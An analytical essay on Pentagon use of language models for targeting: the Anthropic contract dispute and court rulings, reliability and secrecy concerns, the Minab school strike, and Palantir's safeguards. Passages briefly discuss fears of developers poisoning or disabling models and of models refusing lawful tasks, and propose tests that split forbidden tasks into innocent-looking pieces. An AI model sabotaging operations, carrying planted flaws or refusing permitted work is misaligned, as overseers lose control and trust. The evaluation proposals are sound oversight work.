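The Defense Department holds that the law should set the limits on what it does with a model. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. This meant that OpenAI could not impose its own restrictions, whether for moral or technical reasons, on its chatbot on the unclassified GenAI.mil, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

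There is a good democratic argument for leaving these decisions to the government, since voters can remove it and judges can restrain it, while software suppliers are unelected. If every developer set its own limits, what soldiers could do might also change each time Palantir changed models. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Khlaaf, who distrusts these systems for other reasons, also worries that private companies make decisions about warfare that should be the state's.

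The department's practical fear was that a supplier could interfere during an operation. Emil Michael, its research chief, wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence in the California case did not support him. The government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

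Michael had a better argument, based on a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The court treated this as an offer to make the rules more flexible. It may have been, but an officer who needed an exception in the middle of the night would still have had to wait for the company to answer.

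The talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil had begun in autumn 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not the last two. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic might sabotage its product and the second would force it to supply that product. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and writing that "we are very close here".

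The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She also blocked Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

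On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). His concern fits poorly with the finding that Anthropic cannot shut Claude down, though a model could still fail an operation by refusing a request, as the commercial version did at the public health agency. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so they should be able to catch some of these refusals.

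On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

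The lawsuits are about how far the government may punish a company that it could have stopped hiring. A win for Anthropic would not give developers a right to set terms, and Lin herself wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor.

Whether developers can have a real say depends on facts that the companies and the department have not made public. Without revealing any operation, they could start by publishing the signed version of P00003, the blacked-out section of the February agreement, and the terms Microsoft applies in its Secret and Top Secret clouds.

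Someone would also have to show that the limits work on an isolated network. Evaluators with security clearances who answer to neither the developer nor the department could install a model there with all its safeguards, then attempt forbidden tasks, some openly and some broken into innocent-looking pieces. They would record how many the system refused or flagged, and how long it took someone with the power to intervene to read each alert. They should also run lawful military tasks and count how many the system blocked.

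## The case that the models are too unreliable and too hidden for this work

Critics argue that language models make mistakes nobody can predict, that people approving the results quickly won't catch these mistakes, and that secrecy will keep the public from finding out. Their objection applies even to lawful work that every party has agreed to, because neither a usage policy nor a contract can make a model's answers correct.

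Some OpenAI staff thought the company's models were too unreliable to help on a battlefield. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, has warned that secrecy will make it hard to learn what military AI does in war. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at the company, announced her resignation on 7 March 2026, eight days after OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department. According to Ma, she thought that domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

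### Errors that look like good answers

A language model produces statistically likely text, and its false statements can read as smoothly as its true ones. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of 40 reports on a military compound, and the model leaves out the one that mentions a school. The summary would look fine, and the analyst could discover the omission only by reading all 40 reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that models built for fluency are unsuited to validating facts or applying the law of war.

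The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has long had doubts about OpenAI's military work. When OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, called the new policy vague and questioned how the company would enforce it. Later that year, Heidy Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers had worried about AI-designed biological and nuclear weapons while neglecting the use of AI in surveillance and targeting. They warned that commercial models give adversaries new ways to attack military systems, and concluded that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from such models. That would rule out the arrangement between Palantir and Microsoft. Isolating the network solves only part of the problem, because the developer has already trained the model, largely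 on public text, before it is installed there.

The Defense Department shares part of this worry. Ma reported that Michael feared a rogue developer could "poison the model" or deliberately train it to hallucinate. Such sabotage would work only if users failed to notice the false answers, in which case they could also miss accidental errors.

Some of the older criticism is dated. In April 2024 the chief data scientist of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said, according to The Stack, that whenever people got excited about a language model's reasoning, it turned out to be memorisation. Models reason far better now. But he also called them "a really sketchy technology" for analysts who are obliged to be right. Better reasoning only partly meets that objection, because a model can reason well from a record that is ten years out of date and still be wrong.

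The best-known accuracy figures for Maven measure its object-recognition software, not a language model, and are at least two years old. Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, as Livingstone (2026) reported for Military Times in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures still matter here because language models can look for patterns across thousands of such detections, according to a former Maven technology chief cited in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Any errors in the detections would then carry into the language model's analysis.

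### Fourteen seconds per strike

Sankar's claim about strike planning shows how little time may be left for checking. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the figures he gave CBS mean that planning 1,000 strikes once took 4,000 person-hours, or four hours per strike, and now takes four person-hours in total, or about 14 seconds per strike. In Stan's report of the claim, Sankar gives no error rate and doesn't say whether the four hours include checking or who measured them.

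Other estimates of the savings vary widely. Sankar gave different figures in March, which an opinion column in Rudaw quoted. CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites an assessment of Army exercises, and Hvylya summarizes a report in The Economist about a classified study.

| Claim | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar, October 2026: planning 1,000 strikes | 50 people for two weeks | One person for four hours | About 1,000-fold in hours |
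| Sankar, March 2026: targeting 1,000 sites | 50 to 100 analysts for six months, in 2003 | One person for two weeks | About 650- to 1,300-fold in hours |
| Army exercises, 2023–24: matching the best targeting cell of the Iraq War | More than 2,000 staff | About 20 staff | About 100-fold in staff |
| Classified study: planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq War | Full staff | A tenth of the staff | 10-fold in staff |

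Sankar's two claims are hard to reconcile unless planning became 20 times faster between March and October or he was describing different work. The Army's figure is more useful because it comes from exercises, but all four figures measure labour rather than mistakes.

These figures also don't isolate the language model's effect. Most of the Army's saving probably came from other software, since Palantir did not announce Claude for classified networks until November 2024. The closest thing to a separate figure, also for speed, comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helped to run Maven. CSIS reports the official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, the software that recognises objects in images.

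Fourteen seconds would be only part of the human review. The US military compiles lists of fixed targets over many years, and its lawyers scrutinise them. Reviewers then check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). But if planning speeds up a thousandfold and review does not, reviewers will either hold up the operation or spend less time on each target.

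Woodcock and Dorsey think people increasingly ratify what the software gives them. They blame automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, and interfaces that hide where the data came from. They oppose the current approach, but Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, gave Albergotti a similar warning about "short-circuiting critical human review". AIP would log an approval whether or not the officer had checked anything.

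The military answers that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). US forces had by then made 5,500 strikes in 11 days. Even if Cooper is right, the critics' objection may still hold, because the person who decides may know little about the target beyond what is on the screen.

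### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from at least 157 to at least 175, most of them children. In preliminary findings, US military investigators attributed the strike to a "targeting error", an official told The Intercept (2026). The military had mistaken the school for part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, and had used long-outdated coordinates from another defense agency.

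The old data is the best-supported part of the explanation. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a Sky documentary that colleagues had repeatedly warned senior staff about the target database. The agency's rules required it to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but some records had gone unreviewed for much longer, which by his account the leadership considered acceptable.

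People also missed chances to catch the error. Albergotti's sources said that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information placed a school at the site. Reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the target. If they had noticed a change, they could have asked for a closer check by computer vision, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

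The role of software is less clear. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the Iran campaign. Stan notes that Bloomberg returned to the Minab strike in September and reported that some Central Command staff relied on software. This supports the critics' worry about deference, but Maven contains much software besides its language model.

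Maven was using the language model Claude at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators looked into whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. No official finding that Claude was at fault had been made public by July. Albergotti, whose sources blamed people, argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

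Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argue that AI turned it into a strike faster and left less opportunity to verify it. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but for Minab it remains an inference. The base had probably been on a target list for years, and nobody has shown that slower planning would have led anyone to check it again.

They also repeat reports that Grok generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 96 hours. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's finding that Claude had powered Maven's language features up to that spring. None of these accounts attributes any part of the Minab strike to an OpenAI model.

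### What the public has learned

The Minab strike is better evidence for the complaint about secrecy. More than 120 days later, the Pentagon had not formally released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). A US official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site.

Cooper's account doesn't fit well with the preliminary findings, which suggested that the target was simply left over from old records. He told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*.

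In July officials told CNN that the strike had received only part of the standard review, according to the Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026). They said the military had checked whether it hit and destroyed the intended target, but the Pentagon stopped a separate inquiry before investigators could assess the strikes as a whole. By the first check alone, the Minab strike could count as a success, because the missile apparently hit the building planners had chosen.

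The failure at Minab was unusually visible because journalists had video, satellite images and witnesses. If a model in Azure's Top Secret cloud leaves a crucial report out of a summary, outsiders have no such evidence.

The institutions that might investigate such failures are weak. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considers the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warned that President Trump might weaken them further. The Trump administration has also sought to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, although the law requires the department to have one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

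### Palantir's answer

Sankar told CBS that people jump to the idea of AI picking targets, but "that's not what's happening". He described targeting as a process. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) reported in November that the company had gone further and made civilian protection part of its sales argument.

Palantir can point to its Collateral Concern Check, which searches for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian buildings within a radius the customer sets around a proposed target. The search always covers the military's No Strike List of protected sites, and the customer chooses any other data and the number of checks. A related tool, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for signs of civilians in videos, social media posts and reports from aid groups. An officer confirms or rejects each finding. One of Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting decision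 is "fundamentally a decision that a human should make".

These tools address the kind of mistake that seems to have happened at Minab. A check of only the No Strike List would have missed the school if it wasn't on the list, and Palantir acknowledges that the list can be out of date. A check that also covered business listings and recent images might well have found it. It's unclear from public accounts of the strike whether anyone ran such a check. Since the customer decides how widely to search, a commander in a hurry could satisfy the requirement with a narrow check.

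Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, thinks AI could improve the military's record, but she sees a tension between its speed and the time needed to assess who lives near a target. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who likes the tools, told the magazine that they would not apply in a war with China, where planners might face thousands of targets a day. He expected fewer civilians near those targets. But in Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in a day, including a school.

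### Measuring the errors

No public test measures how often OpenAI's models make mistakes inside Palantir's software, or how often users catch them. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no error rates. It also cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report found that the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for its plan to link the services' command systems, or tracked progress towards them. Maven is now central to that plan, but the auditors reviewed how the plan was managed and did not test a model.

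Neither side has therefore proved whether language models make targeting worse, as the critics argue, or safer, as Palantir claims. Palantir and the department are much better placed to find out, because they have the records.

They could give teams of analysts a set of old target files, some with outdated entries that wrongly list a school or clinic as military. Half the teams would use Maven with a current OpenAI model, and half would use it with the language model switched off. Each team would work once at a normal pace and once at the pace of the first day in Iran. Counting the civilian sites each team approved and the genuine military targets it rejected would show whether the model helps and whether human approval still works at speed.

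A test can't reproduce everything that happens in a war, so reviewers would also need reports of real failures. Each report should list the model, the cloud, the classification level, what the model got wrong, who approved the result and what happened next. The reports could stay classified if cleared reviewers outside the department and Palantir could read them all and publish the totals.
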